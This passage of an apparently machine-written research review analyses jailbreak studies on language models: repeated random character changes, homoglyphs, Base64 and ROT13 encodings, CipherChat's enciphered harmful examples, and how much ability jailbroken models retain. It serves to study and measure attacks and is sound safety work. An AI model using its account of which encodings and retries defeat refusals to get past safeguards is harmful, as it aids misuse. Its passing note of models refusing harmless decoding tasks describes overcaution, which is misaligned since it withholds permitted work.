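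The tries also have to be independent. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that they had been sending one model the same prompt 100 times at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. The responses were genuine, but the 100 amounted to one attempt. They now recommend counting the distinct responses to each prompt. A tester who lowercases prompts and runs the target at temperature 0 could easily make the same mistake.

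### Why differences between prompts change the curve

The formula describes one prompt. A test set contains many, and some are much more likely to draw a harmful response than others. Suppose every prompt in one set has *p* = 0.01, while in another set half the prompts have *p* = 0.02 and the other half never fail. The average is 1% in both:

| Tries per prompt | All prompts at 1% | Half at 2%, half at zero |
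|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

After 100 tries, 87% of the prompts in the weaker half have failed. The other half cannot fail, so the overall rate is 43%. Concentrating the risk in fewer prompts lowers the overall rate because repeated failures on the same prompt count only once. A tester who put the average *p* into the formula would expect 63% and might attribute the 20-point difference to a defence.

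The replication in *Depth, Not Breadth* shows how large this effect can be. It used the same kinds of character changes on 100 harmful requests, with 100 tries each and no added defence:

| Model | Harmful responses per try | Expected if all requests were alike | Requests with at least one harmful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3% | over 99.9% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | over 99.9% | 92% |
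| Gemma-2-9B | 4.3% | 98.7% | 62% |

The third column applies the formula to the second. In every model, some requests were much harder than the average suggests.

Such differences can also produce the power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and found that each prompt followed the simple formula. For each prompt, the chance that every try failed fell exponentially with the number of tries, but the average of this chance over all prompts fell much more slowly.

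A simplified case shows how this happens. Suppose the prompts' values of *p* are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average share that survives *k* tries is

∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)^*k* d*p* = 1/(*k* + 1)

After 9 tries a tenth of the prompts have survived, and after 99 tries a hundredth. Ten times as many tries leave about a tenth as many survivors, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. The easy prompts fail almost at once, so nearly all the survivors are the few with a tiny *p*. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, more generally, the exponent is *b* if the density of prompts near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1). When more prompts have a tiny *p*, *b* is smaller and the curve is flatter.

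This also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception, failing faster than any power law predicts. It had no group of very resistant prompts, and every prompt in the set succeeded within the permitted number of tries.

### Predicting many tries from a few

To avoid sending 10,000 versions of every prompt, several researchers have tried to predict the result from a smaller test. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found that the obvious method underestimates the risk, sometimes badly. That method is to measure each prompt's failure rate, put it into the formula and average the answers.

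The problem comes from prompts with no failures in the small test. A prompt with a true *p* of 0.5% has a 61% chance of drawing no harmful response in 100 tries. The method would then set its *p* to zero and predict that it will never fail, although it has a 99% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 tries.

Feng and colleagues instead fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities, to the whole set of prompts. It has two parameters, *α* and *β*, and for large *N* it gives

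ASR ≈ 1 − *CN*^(−*α*)

where *C* depends on both parameters. The fitted curve allows for prompts whose *p* is too small to show up in the test. The researchers then replicated the character changes on 159 requests and compared predictions from 100 tries with the actual result at 1,000:

| Model | Judge | Actual | Simple method | Beta method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench classifier | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
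| GPT-4.1-mini | LLM classifier | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench classifier | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LLM classifier | 88.0% | 65.4% | 88.9% |

The beta method's forecasts were much closer to the actual rates in every row. But switching judges changed Llama's actual rate by nearly ten points, so even a perfect forecast depends on which judge decides what counts as harmful.

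Rankings can also change with the number of tries. In one comparison on GPT-4.1-mini, a model trained to write attack text succeeded more often than character changes on the first try, but by the fifteenth try the character changes had the higher success rate. A scanner that sends only one version of each prompt could therefore rank two transformations in the wrong order.

More recent work questions whether the curve is a power law. In *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026), the exponent drifts upward as the number of tries grows, so a power law fitted to a small test would underestimate the risk when there are more tries. Hughes and colleagues had already seen forecasts that were too low for the models with the highest final rates. Biroli also argues that an exponential fall reported by other researchers at very high numbers of tries could come from the limited size of the test set, because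 once only the few hardest prompts are left, the total has to behave like a single prompt.

Biroli's model predicted results at 10,000 tries from data on at most 100 tries. Most of the evidence comes from adding random noise to the vectors inside five open models. Character changes were only a supplementary check, so the evidence is less direct for text that a user could type.

The replications confirm that random character changes can defeat refusals in small open models and in GPT-4.1-mini, but they do not include any current frontier model.

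### Homoglyphs and other special characters

A homoglyph is a character that looks like another one. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look nearly identical on screen, but a computer stores them as different characters. If someone replaces a Latin "a" in "capital" with the Cyrillic one, a reader sees no difference, but the tokenizer can no longer use its ordinary token for the word.

Sarabamoun (2025), in *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models*, tested homoglyphs alongside three other families of changes:

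- control characters, such as invisible zero-width spaces inside words
- structural changes, such as reordered letters and broken-up words
- encodings, such as Base64, hexadecimal and leetspeak

The study used ten harmful prompts and up to five variants for each type of change, for a stated total of more than 2,800 attempts on seven open models. Its success rates, counted per attempt, were:

| Model | Control characters | Homoglyphs | Structural | Encodings |
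|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 3.8B | 52% | 42% | 44% | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 76% | 92% | 84% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 84% | 80% | 70% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 28% | 26% | 66% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 82% | 86% | 86% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 56% | 56% | 72% | 72% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4% | 10% | 32% | 28% |

Swapping in letters from another script was the most effective kind of homoglyph change, succeeding in 58.7% of attempts on average. The least effective kind succeeded in 42.1%.

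These rates are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report rates for the same ten prompts in plain text. Mistral 7B might have answered most of them in plain text too. Its 92% for homoglyphs would then reflect weak refusal training rather than a weakness to unusual letters. The Cyrillic experiment in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* included plain text and harmless prompts, and Llama-3.1-8B refused more often after the change.

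The scoring is another problem. Sarabamoun classified responses mainly by keywords, sentiment scores, toxicity scores and pattern matching, and checked only borderline cases by hand. Keyword matching may miss a reply that misunderstands the prompt without refusing it. The study also cut responses off at 512 tokens. The DeepSeek-R1 models reason at length before they answer, so some responses may have ended before the model reached a refusal.

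*SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of refusal, shows how much this scoring choice can matter. Most of the models it tested could not understand or carry out encoded requests and often replied with nonsense. The benchmark counted nonsense as refusal, and the models' compliance fell by 15 to 68 percentage points. A scorer that treats any reply without a refusal as a success would have counted the same nonsense as success. The two studies tested different models, so scoring may not explain the whole disagreement.

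The special-character results also contain a discrepancy. The seven structural rates in the table average 64.9%. The paper reports the same figure for reordered letters, which it calls the most effective structural change, and a range of about 45% to 65% across structural changes. The average across these changes should be lower than the rate for the most effective one, unless nearly all the attempts used it.

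Sarabamoun also measured how closely success on one model matched success on another. The average correlation was 0.72 for encodings, 0.28 for structural changes and 0.43 overall. Sarabamoun interprets the 0.72 as a sign of a systemic weakness in how models validate encoded input, but some requests may be easier than others on every model. Without using encodings, Hughes and colleagues found rank correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8 between most of their models in how many tries each request needed. Sarabamoun used only ten prompts, so a few easy ones could produce much of the 0.72.

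The paper's data do not establish its explanations. It attributes the success of encodings partly to software that automatically decodes text before the model reads it, but it did not test for such software, and a model can also decode text by itself. It names architecture and training as the main reasons that some models resist better than others, but the seven models also differ in size, training data and safety training, so the experiment cannot separate these causes. Even comparing the four DeepSeek-R1 models does not isolate the effect of size, because DeepSeek built them from different base models.

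## Experiments that encode the request

A prompt with random capitals is still readable, but few people can read one in Base64 without a decoder. The results of experiments with encoded requests therefore depend on a model's ability to read the encoding as well as on its refusal training. Researchers have recently measured this ability separately, using harmless text, and their results help explain the older findings on refusal.

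### What different encodings demand of a model

The encodings in these studies fall into three groups:

| Kind | "What" in encoded form | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Standard computer encodings, such as Base64 and hexadecimal | 57 68 61 74 (hexadecimal) | Look up character codes or regroup bits |
| Letter substitution, such as ROT13 | Jung | Replace each letter by a fixed rule |
| Schemes taught within the prompt | ◆○▲□ | Learn a new table from the prompt and apply it |

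All of these are trivial for a short computer program. They are harder for a language model because, as *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) points out, most ciphers work on single characters while models learn from words and parts of words.

Familiarity makes up for some of this difficulty. Many web pages contain Base64, and in *LLMs Understand Base64*, a 2024 blog post, Florian Hartmann suggests that models learn to read it because doing so helps them predict the text of those pages. Models lack this exposure to rare schemes, even those with equally simple rules. For example, the Caesar cipher shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. ROT13 uses a shift of 13, and a shift of 12 is just as simple but much less common. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), Qwen2.5-32B decoded none of the messages exactly at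 a shift of 12. Its character error rate was 0.83 to 0.89, meaning that correcting its output would take more than eight edits for every ten characters. GPT-4o solved one message at a shift of six by writing out the mapping for each letter, but it got another message wrong.

Length matters because errors accumulate. Base64 turns every three characters into a group of four. If a model decodes each group correctly with probability *q*, and its errors are independent, it decodes *n* groups without a mistake with probability

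*q*^*n*

At *q* = 99%, a model would decode all ten groups of "What is the capital of France?" correctly about 90% of the time. For a 1,200-character prompt, which has 400 groups, that falls to under 2%. Some encodings lengthen the text far more than others. The 30-character question about France takes 30 characters in ROT13, 40 in Base64, 60 in hexadecimal and 240 in binary.

A model can answer an encoded question correctly without decoding it perfectly. For example, it can still answer "Paris" if it decodes the question as "What is the capitol of Franse?" But models also tend to fill gaps with plausible words, which can change the request without leaving any sign of an error. In an example from *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025), a model decoded a sentence about "patients with hypertension" as one about "patience with your expectations". The rest of the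 sentence was mostly correct, so a score based on matching characters would understate how much the meaning had changed.

### Base64 and ROT13 in 2023

Wei and colleagues ran the best-known early tests in April and May 2023. They sent 32 harmful prompts once each to GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and labelled the responses by hand as harmful, refused or unclear. Unclear responses were off topic or showed that the model had not understood. Each cell below gives the harmful share, then the unclear share, and the model refused the rest.

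| Condition | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3% / 3% | 0% / 0% | 3% / 0% |
| Base64 prompt with no instructions | 16% / 3% | 3% / 3% | 0% / 100% |
| Base64 prompt with an instruction to respond | 9% / 3% | 0% / 3% | 0% / 47% |
| Plain prompt, response in Base64 | 6% / 0% | 3% / 3% | 0% / 91% |
| Prompt and response in Base64 | 34% / 0% | 38% / 6% | 3% / 91% |
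| ROT13 prompt | 16% / 62% | 3% / 91% | 6% / 75% |
| Base64 with a fixed opening phrase and a ban on refusing | 56% / 9% | 66% / 16% | 0% / 100% |

The bare Base64 prompt is closest to what garak's Base64 buff appears to send. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to five of these prompts, compared with one in plain text. Claude v1.3 gave a harmful answer to one of the Base64 prompts. Both models refused most of the others, so they could usually decode a request and decline it. Rates of harmful answers were high only when the response was also in Base64 or when the encoding was combined with other techniques.

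Each prompt accounts for about three percentage points, so small differences mean little. Wei and colleagues concluded that encoding the prompt mattered more than encoding the response. Their evidence from GPT-4 was three harmful answers when the prompt was encoded and two when the response was. Claude v1.3 showed the opposite order, with no harmful answers when the prompt was encoded and one when the response was.

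The ROT13 results look mild only because the models understood so little. One response to a request about guns offered websites for fonts. GPT-4 gave only 12 clear responses to the 32 ROT13 prompts, and five of these were harmful. For bare Base64, five of 31 clear responses were harmful. GPT-4 may have been less likely to refuse requests it understood in ROT13 than in Base64. However, 12 responses is a small sample, and the ROT13 prompts it understood may not have been typical.

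Wei and colleagues also sent a harmless control question, whose answer was "unicorn", in every condition. A model's answer did not reliably show how well it could read the encoded text. GPT-4 answered correctly in ROT13 but misunderstood most of the harmful prompts. Claude v1.3 failed the control question when both prompt and response were in Base64, yet gave harmful answers to 12 of the 32 prompts in that condition. Testers need several control questions, preferably as long and complex as the test prompts.

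The most effective combinations added rules about style and content to the Base64 encoding, the opening phrase and the ban on refusing. Wei and colleagues tested two of these combinations on 317 new prompts that neither GPT-4 nor Claude v1.3 would answer in plain text. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 86% and 93% of the prompts, and Claude v1.3 to 89% and 87%. These rates reflect the whole combination, not Base64 alone. The labels did not measure the quality or accuracy of the answers, so it is unclear whether the encoded requests produced anything useful.

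### CipherChat

A model that does not know a cipher well may still be able to use it if the prompt explains it. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, tested this with a framework called CipherChat. Its system prompt, the instructions the model reads before the user's message, gives the model the role of a cipher expert, explains how the cipher works, and provides three enciphered examples of harmful requests with harmful answers. The user's request follows in the same cipher. The model is supposed to reply in cipher, and a simple program decodes its reply.

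The researchers tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 199 prompts in each of 11 areas of harm, in English and Chinese. People checked whether 50 responses per cipher were valid, meaning natural and relevant to the request. GPT-4 judged whether responses were unsafe. The table gives the English results for prompts about crime, with unsafe responses shown as a share of all responses. A dash means the model produced almost no valid responses.

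| Prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo, valid | GPT-3.5 Turbo, unsafe | GPT-4, valid | GPT-4, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Plain text with harmful examples | 100% | 3.5% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Atbash (reversed alphabet) | 0% | – | 24% | – |
| Morse code | 0% | – | 86% | 55.3% |
| Caesar cipher, shift of 3 | 0% | – | 94% | 73.4% |
| Character codes (ASCII) | 48% | 37.2% | 100% | 68.3% |

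Yuan and colleagues concluded that more powerful models are less safe in cipher, and the overall rates support this. Across all 11 areas, 23.7% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses to character codes were unsafe, compared with 72.1% of GPT-4's. But GPT-3.5 Turbo looked safer mainly because it failed to follow the cipher more often, not because it was better at refusing what it understood. Only about 48% of its responses to character codes were valid, and 37.2% of all its responses were unsafe. If all the unsafe responses were valid, about 78% of its valid responses were unsafe, compared with 68% for GPT-4.

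Greater ability did not always mean less safety. Claude 2 gave valid responses to 96% of the prompts in character codes, and none of those responses was unsafe. It could not use the Caesar cipher at all. The Llama 2 and Falcon models tested had almost no success with either scheme.

The harmful examples in the system prompt make CipherChat very different from a scanner that only encodes its test prompts. Yuan and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the prompt to see what each contributed to GPT-4's unsafe responses:

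| Version of the prompt | Morse code | Caesar cipher | Character codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 55.3% | 73.4% | 68.3% |
| Without the role and instructions | 60.8% | 52.8% | 57.8% |
| With harmless examples instead of harmful ones | 39.7% | 25.6% | 2.0% |
| With no examples | – | – | 6.5% |

The high rate of unsafe responses required both character codes and harmful examples. Character codes with harmless examples had almost no effect, and harmful examples in plain text produced unsafe responses only 1.0% of the time. But Morse code and the Caesar cipher still produced many unsafe responses with harmless examples, so those ciphers did weaken GPT-4's refusals. GPT-4 could hardly use either cipher without examples.

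In the "SelfCipher" condition, the system prompt told the model that it was an expert in an unspecified "Cipher Code", but the examples, the request and the response were all in ordinary language. In English, 70.9% of GPT-4's responses were unsafe. The rate fell to 1.0% when the researchers replaced "Cipher Code" with "English". Describing a conversation as encoded can therefore change what a model does, even when nothing is encoded. The direction of the change depends on the model and the wording. Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, refused far more harmless prompts when a template told it that ordinary text was encoded.

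The instructions also affect whether a model answers an encoded request or only translates it. In preliminary tests, Yuan and colleagues found that models tended to translate enciphered text into ordinary language unless the prompt told them not to. Hartmann suggests that a model treats Base64 much like French and follows the request instead of just translating it.

Yuan and colleagues also made up ciphers by randomly reassigning the letters of the alphabet. These ciphers failed even with more than ten examples, so the models of 2023 seem to have relied on what they had learned about existing ciphers. Yuan and colleagues cite other research in which models could learn new substitutions for whole words, which is consistent with models learning from words and parts of words.

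### How well newer models decode

*Base64Bench*, published in October 2025, measures Base64 ability with harmless text. It contains 1,700 strings of 34 types, from common words to long runs of random characters, and asks models to encode and decode each one without tools or written reasoning. Its scores use the Levenshtein distance *d*, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the model's answer *a* into the correct text *t*:

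similarity = 1 − *d*(*a*, *t*) / max(length of *a*, length of *t*)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 75.9% of the tasks exactly right, Claude Sonnet 4 got 73.7%, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning got 65.8%. When a similarity of 0.95 was enough to count as correct, the Claude models' scores rose to 91.6% and 89.7%, so many of their failures were only a few characters off. Models with about 8 billion parameters did very poorly except on some common words. Most models decoded better than they encoded, so a test that asks for a response in Base64 is harder than one that only encodes the prompt.

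Random text helps show whether a model has learned a general method or only memorised common strings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly decoded 58% of random strings of about 130 characters, far too many for memory to explain. If errors are independent, that implies about 98.8% accuracy on each group of four Base64 characters. At the same accuracy, it would decode about 4% of strings of 800 characters. It was the only model to decode any random strings of 800 characters or more. Ordinary prose is easier because a model can use context to guess a doubtful word, although this also allows errors like the one that changed "guns" to "fonts".

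The benchmark's scores leave out Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 because these models too often refused the harmless task or set off filters on their output. The benchmark also uses disguised versions of made-up passwords and keys, because realistic ones sometimes caused refusals. A current model's refusal of encoded text is therefore weak evidence that the model has found something harmful in the text.

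*Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) scores approximate decoding more strictly. It requires a character similarity of at least 0.75 and a match on at least 60% of the meaningful words. Suppose a model decodes the question about France as "What is the capital of Greece?" Only three of 30 characters differ, so the similarity is 0.9 even though the most important word is wrong. The answer fails because it matches only one of the two meaningful words ("capital" but not "France"). Exact copies pass automatically.

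By this measure, the language models underlying two safety filters, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, recovered none of the text in Base64, hexadecimal or binary. Llama Guard 3's underlying model recovered about 2% of the text in ROT13. The zeros should be read with some caution because, according to the study, its decoding measurement is valid for only three of the encodings for Llama Guard 3 and four for WildGuard. A model may also partly understand a message that it fails to write out.

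### Whether encoded requests produce useful answers

A model has to read an encoded request and then solve the problem in it, and early studies of harmful requests rarely checked how well models did the second step. Some researchers use the term "jailbreak tax" for the ability a model loses under a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get past its safeguards. If the tax is high, a harmful answer may be too poor to help anyone.

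In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this tax for five Claude models. The researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They took 28 jailbreaks from published research, expert testers and Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Nineteen use ciphers, from standard encodings to elaborate schemes invented for the purpose. The other nine use techniques such as role-play, false instructions and added strings of characters.

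The test questions were multiple-choice and mostly about biology, because many of the jailbreaks targeted safeguards against biological weapons. They were harmless, so the models could answer them normally in plain text. For each combination of model, jailbreak and benchmark, the researchers:

1. put each question into ten different prompt formats, for example asking for an immediate answer, for careful reasoning or for a full decoding first
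2. applied the jailbreak, encoding the formatted question if it used a cipher
3. collected the model's answers and compared them with the correct ones
4. kept the accuracy of the best format, as a determined attacker would.

They did the same without a jailbreak and calculated

relative loss = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak / accuracy without it)

For example, a fall from 80% to 60% is a relative loss of 25%. The table shows accuracy on two of the five benchmarks, GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) and CloningScenarios (DNA cloning problems). The figures with jailbreaks are averages over all 28 jailbreaks. The last column gives the average relative loss over the five benchmarks, and its four middle values are calculated from the published accuracies.

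| Model | GPQA Diamond, plain | With jailbreaks | CloningScenarios, plain | With jailbreaks | Average relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 57.6% | 39.7% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 63.6% | 44.7% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 66.7% | 48.4% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 75.8% | 62.7% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 75.8% | 62.7% | 11.4% |
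| Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking | 92.4% | 87.3% | 97.0% | 73.2% | 7.7% |

The stronger models lost much less accuracy. On every benchmark, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking was more accurate under the average jailbreak than Sonnet 4.5 was in plain text. Common encodings such as Base64 and Morse code barely reduced the stronger models' accuracy, but a few of the invented ciphers remained difficult for every model.

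These averages understate the loss from ciphers, because the other jailbreaks mostly had little effect on any model above Haiku 4.5. For Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, the average loss under the 19 ciphers could be as high as 11%, still a modest loss, if the other nine jailbreaks had no effect.

The relative loss also understates the damage because models can guess some answers correctly. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so a model that understood nothing would still score about 25%. Haiku 4.5 had a relative loss of 39%, but it lost about 64% of its advantage over guessing. For Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, the same adjustment raises the loss only from 5.5% to 7.6%. In the two-turn formats, the second turn also gave the answer options in plain text, which could help a model that had decoded the question badly. The loss might be larger for written answers to fully encoded requests.

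### Why the loss varies

Decoding ability explains much of the difference between models. Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between successful decoding and correct answers in the responses of Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 on GPQA Diamond. Opus 4.5 could decode four of the ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. The best prompt format also changed with ability. Haiku 4.5 most often did best when asked directly for the answer, while Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking most often did best when told to decode everything first. A scanner that sends each encoded prompt in only one format may therefore underestimate what a strong model can do.

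Models also tended to lose more accuracy when a jailbreak added more tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.69 over all 28 jailbreaks and 0.59 among the ciphers alone. The researchers found no significant correlation between accuracy loss and perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. They concluded that the amount of text to decode matters more than how strange it looks. This does not rule out an effect of familiarity, because an unfamiliar cipher that repeats the same few symbols can have low perplexity.

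Tasks that need more reasoning lost more accuracy. Asking models to reason in plain text raised their accuracy by about 25 percentage points on GPQA Diamond but only about one point on the biology part of WMDP, which mainly tests recall. The average relative losses were 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP biology. On CloningScenarios, maximum thinking raised Opus 4.6's plain accuracy from 75.8% to 97.0%, but its accuracy with jailbreaks only from 62.7% to 73.2%. Encoding these long problems typically added about 16,000 tokens. The plain scores are consistent with a set of only 33 questions, in which case each question would be worth about three points.

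A preliminary test with an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools, produced much larger losses. The researchers gave 30 biology tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals. When they encoded only the task, the agent decoded it once and then worked in plain English. They therefore told it to keep working in cipher and applied nine jailbreaks, five of them ciphers. The average relative loss was 40%, although one simple cipher caused a loss of less than 2%. Depending on the cipher, the agent stayed in cipher for an average of 28% to 77% of its turns and used plain text in the rest. The results may therefore understate the loss from working entirely in cipher.

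A strong model can often decode a question, reason about it in plain text and give a good answer, so it is unsafe to assume that encoded requests yield poor answers. That assumption was reasonable for weaker models. Zhu and colleagues note that earlier work on Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku found losses from almost nothing to more than 90%, depending on the jailbreak. The assumption may also hold for tasks that a model has to carry out in cipher, since other research they cite found that models can translate a cipher accurately and still struggle to reason in it.

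Zhu and colleagues measured ability, not refusal. In a separate test with 25 harmful biology prompts, Anthropic's latest filter blocked most of the jailbreaks almost every time. Some complex ciphers got past it in 52% to 92% of cases, but reduced the models' accuracy by about a third. An automated attack that adds text without encoding the question got past it in 92% to 100% of cases and reduced accuracy by less than 5%, so an attacker who can find such text has little reason to use a cipher.

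### What depends on the model generation

In experiments from 2023 to 2026, models consistently gave few harmful answers in encodings they could not decode, and made more errors on longer encoded messages. The instructions and examples around the encoded text sometimes mattered more than the encoding, as in CipherChat.

The encodings that models can read have changed quickly. Wei and colleagues wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 could not reliably follow ROT13 but that a successor might. GPT-4 also failed with random alphabets, whereas the strongest Claude models now lose little accuracy under several ciphers that assign new symbols to letters. An encoding that was too hard for one model may therefore be a valid test of refusal for the next, and a low attack success rate on the older model is weak evidence about the newer one.

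Better decoding has not consistently made models more or less likely to refuse. In 2023, GPT-4 gave many unsafe answers in character codes and Claude 2 gave none, although both could read the codes. In the pruning experiments on Qwen2.5, Base64 raised the average harmfulness of responses only slightly. More reasoning may help a model decode a request, but it does not always make the model more likely to refuse it. When OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in a joint exercise with Anthropic, the models resisted one type of jailbreak better with reasoning turned off.

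There is little public evidence on how often the frontier models of 2026 answer harmful requests because of an encoding alone. Overall jailbreak rates don't isolate this effect. For example, *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 22.6% over 3,312 tests of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but this figure combines different techniques.

Two tests of encoding gave very different results for the open model gpt-oss-20b. Sarabamoun reported that 28% of encoded attempts succeeded. An entry in AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, records that the model passed garak's Base64 probe in 252 of 256 cases, a failure rate of 1.6%. Sarabamoun counted apparent compliance with harmful requests, while garak's probe counts decoded payloads. The pass count does not show whether the model refused, decoded the text incorrectly or did not try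 to decode it.

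## What a difference in responses can and cannot show

To answer an encoded request, a model has to decode the text, recognise the request in it, and comply rather than refuse. The attack success rate (ASR) records only the final result, so two models can have almost the same ASR for different reasons.

### The stages behind a score

Suppose a tester sends 200 encoded harmful prompts to each of two invented models:

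| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts it decodes | 40 (20%) | 190 (95%) |
| Decoded prompts it acts on | 20 (50%) | 19 (10%) |
| ASR, per prompt | 10% | 9.5% |

Model A has weak refusals, but it decodes so few prompts that this rarely matters. If a later version decoded 95% of the prompts and still acted on half of those, its ASR would rise to 47.5%. Model B already decodes nearly all of the prompts, so better decoding could raise its ASR to only 10%.

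The middle stage can hide a weakness too, because a model may decode a message correctly and then treat it as text to translate. Let *d* be the share of prompts that the model decodes, *u* the share of those that it treats as requests, and *a* the share of those requests that it acts on. The ASR is then

*d* × *u* × *a*

A third model with *d* = 80%, *u* = 50% and *a* = 25% would also score 10%. Adding a plain instruction to answer the decoded question could double that score by raising *u* to 100%, even if the model's refusals stayed the same.

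Measuring the stages separately makes the estimates somewhat less precise. Model A's 50% comes from only 40 prompts, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 65%. Model B's 10% comes from 190 prompts, with an interval of about 6% to 15%. The two models clearly differ in how often they act on what they decode, although their ASRs are nearly equal. The 40 prompts that Model A decoded may also be unusually short or simple, so the tester should compare the results with those for the plain versions of the same 40.

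### Response patterns and the controls that separate them

Sorting the responses into five patterns gives a first idea of where a model stopped:

| Pattern | What it suggests | Control that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion: the model asks what the text is or misreads it | It could not decode the prompt | It also fails when asked only to decode, and fails on harmless requests in the same encoding |
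| Decoding only: it writes out the request and stops | It can read the prompt but took decoding as the task | It also decodes harmless questions without answering them |
| Refusal after decoding: it declines and names the subject | Its refusals extend to this encoding | It answers harmless requests in the same encoding |
| Compliance: it answers the encoded request | Its safeguards failed on this prompt | It refuses the baseline prompt in the same number of tries |
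| Unrelated output: it writes about something else | It decoded the prompt wrongly or guessed | Its attempt to decode the prompt contains the same mistake |

A refusal that does not name the subject of the prompt is weak evidence that the model understood it. Zhang and colleagues tested four models on harmful and harmless prompts in two encodings. The models could not recover any of the text, yet they refused nearly all of the prompts. A test with only harmful prompts would have given them almost perfect safety scores.

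The harmless requests should match the harmful ones in length and difficulty, or a model might treat the two groups differently only because it can read one better. Zhang and colleagues left out this check for most of their work and added it later. In 15 of 16 combinations of model and encoding, decoding rates for harmful and harmless prompts were within two percentage points of each other. The exception was Tülu 3, which decoded 88% of the harmful prompts and 78% of the harmless ones when they were written in Cyrillic letters. That ten-point difference is much too small to explain the 46-point difference in its refusals.

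Responses to a decode-only request need careful scoring, because a model can copy a string without reading it. *Unread or Unenforced?* gives the model the encoded text in a separate run, asks for only the decoded version, and flags any response that repeats a stretch of 24 characters from the encoded text. It also keeps the raw scores for every prompt, so a researcher can change the pass mark later without running the model again.

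This control can underestimate or overestimate how well a model decodes the test prompts. A model may refuse to write out a harmful sentence that it has decoded, which is another reason to include harmless text. It may also decode well when asked but not try to decode an unexplained string, which is what garak's Base64 buff appears to send. If harmful answers become more common when the prompt includes an instruction to decode first, like the one Zhu and colleagues used, poor decoding was probably making them less common.

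If the encoded prompt is surrounded by instructions, the tester also needs to try the plain request inside the same instructions, as in garak's quoted-printable intent probe. A sample of the transformed prompts is also worth reading, because a language model used to rewrite prompts may refuse, and the scanner may then send the refusal to the target instead of the prompt.

### The IBM study of Base64

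A study from IBM Research shows how hard it is to interpret results without these controls. Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, tested seven open models of up to 8 billion parameters on the 520 harmful prompts of AdvBench, a widely used test set. They wanted to know whether a model's ASR stays the same when the form of the prompt changes, and whether it depends on how developers trained the model to behave safely. The models represent three training methods:

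- supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses examples of good responses
- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people are likely to prefer
- direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns directly from pairs of better and worse responses.

The researchers could include or omit three parts of each prompt. The first was an alignment prompt, which usually told the model to be cautious and harmless. The second was an instruction template, which told it to open with a phrase of agreement if it knew the answer and otherwise to reply "No, I don't know." The third was an attack, which used Base64, random character changes, a string of optimised tokens, or emotional blackmail. The Base64 version included a plain English instruction to respond to the encoded request.

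A judge model rated each response from 1 (harmless) to 5 (harmful), and ratings of 3 or more counted as successes. The table below compares Base64 with plain prompts, both with the alignment prompt and template. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of prompts that led to a success, and all figures in the published column are percentages.

| Model | Training | Base64 | Plain, as published | Plain, probable value |
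|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | RLHF | 24.23% | 0.09% | 9% |
| Llama 3 8B | RLHF | 1.73% | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Zephyr 7B | DPO | 11.73% | 20% | 20% |
| Zephyr 7B | SFT | 96.15% | 80.38% | 80.38% |
| Vicuna 7B | SFT | 8% | 0.57% | 57% |
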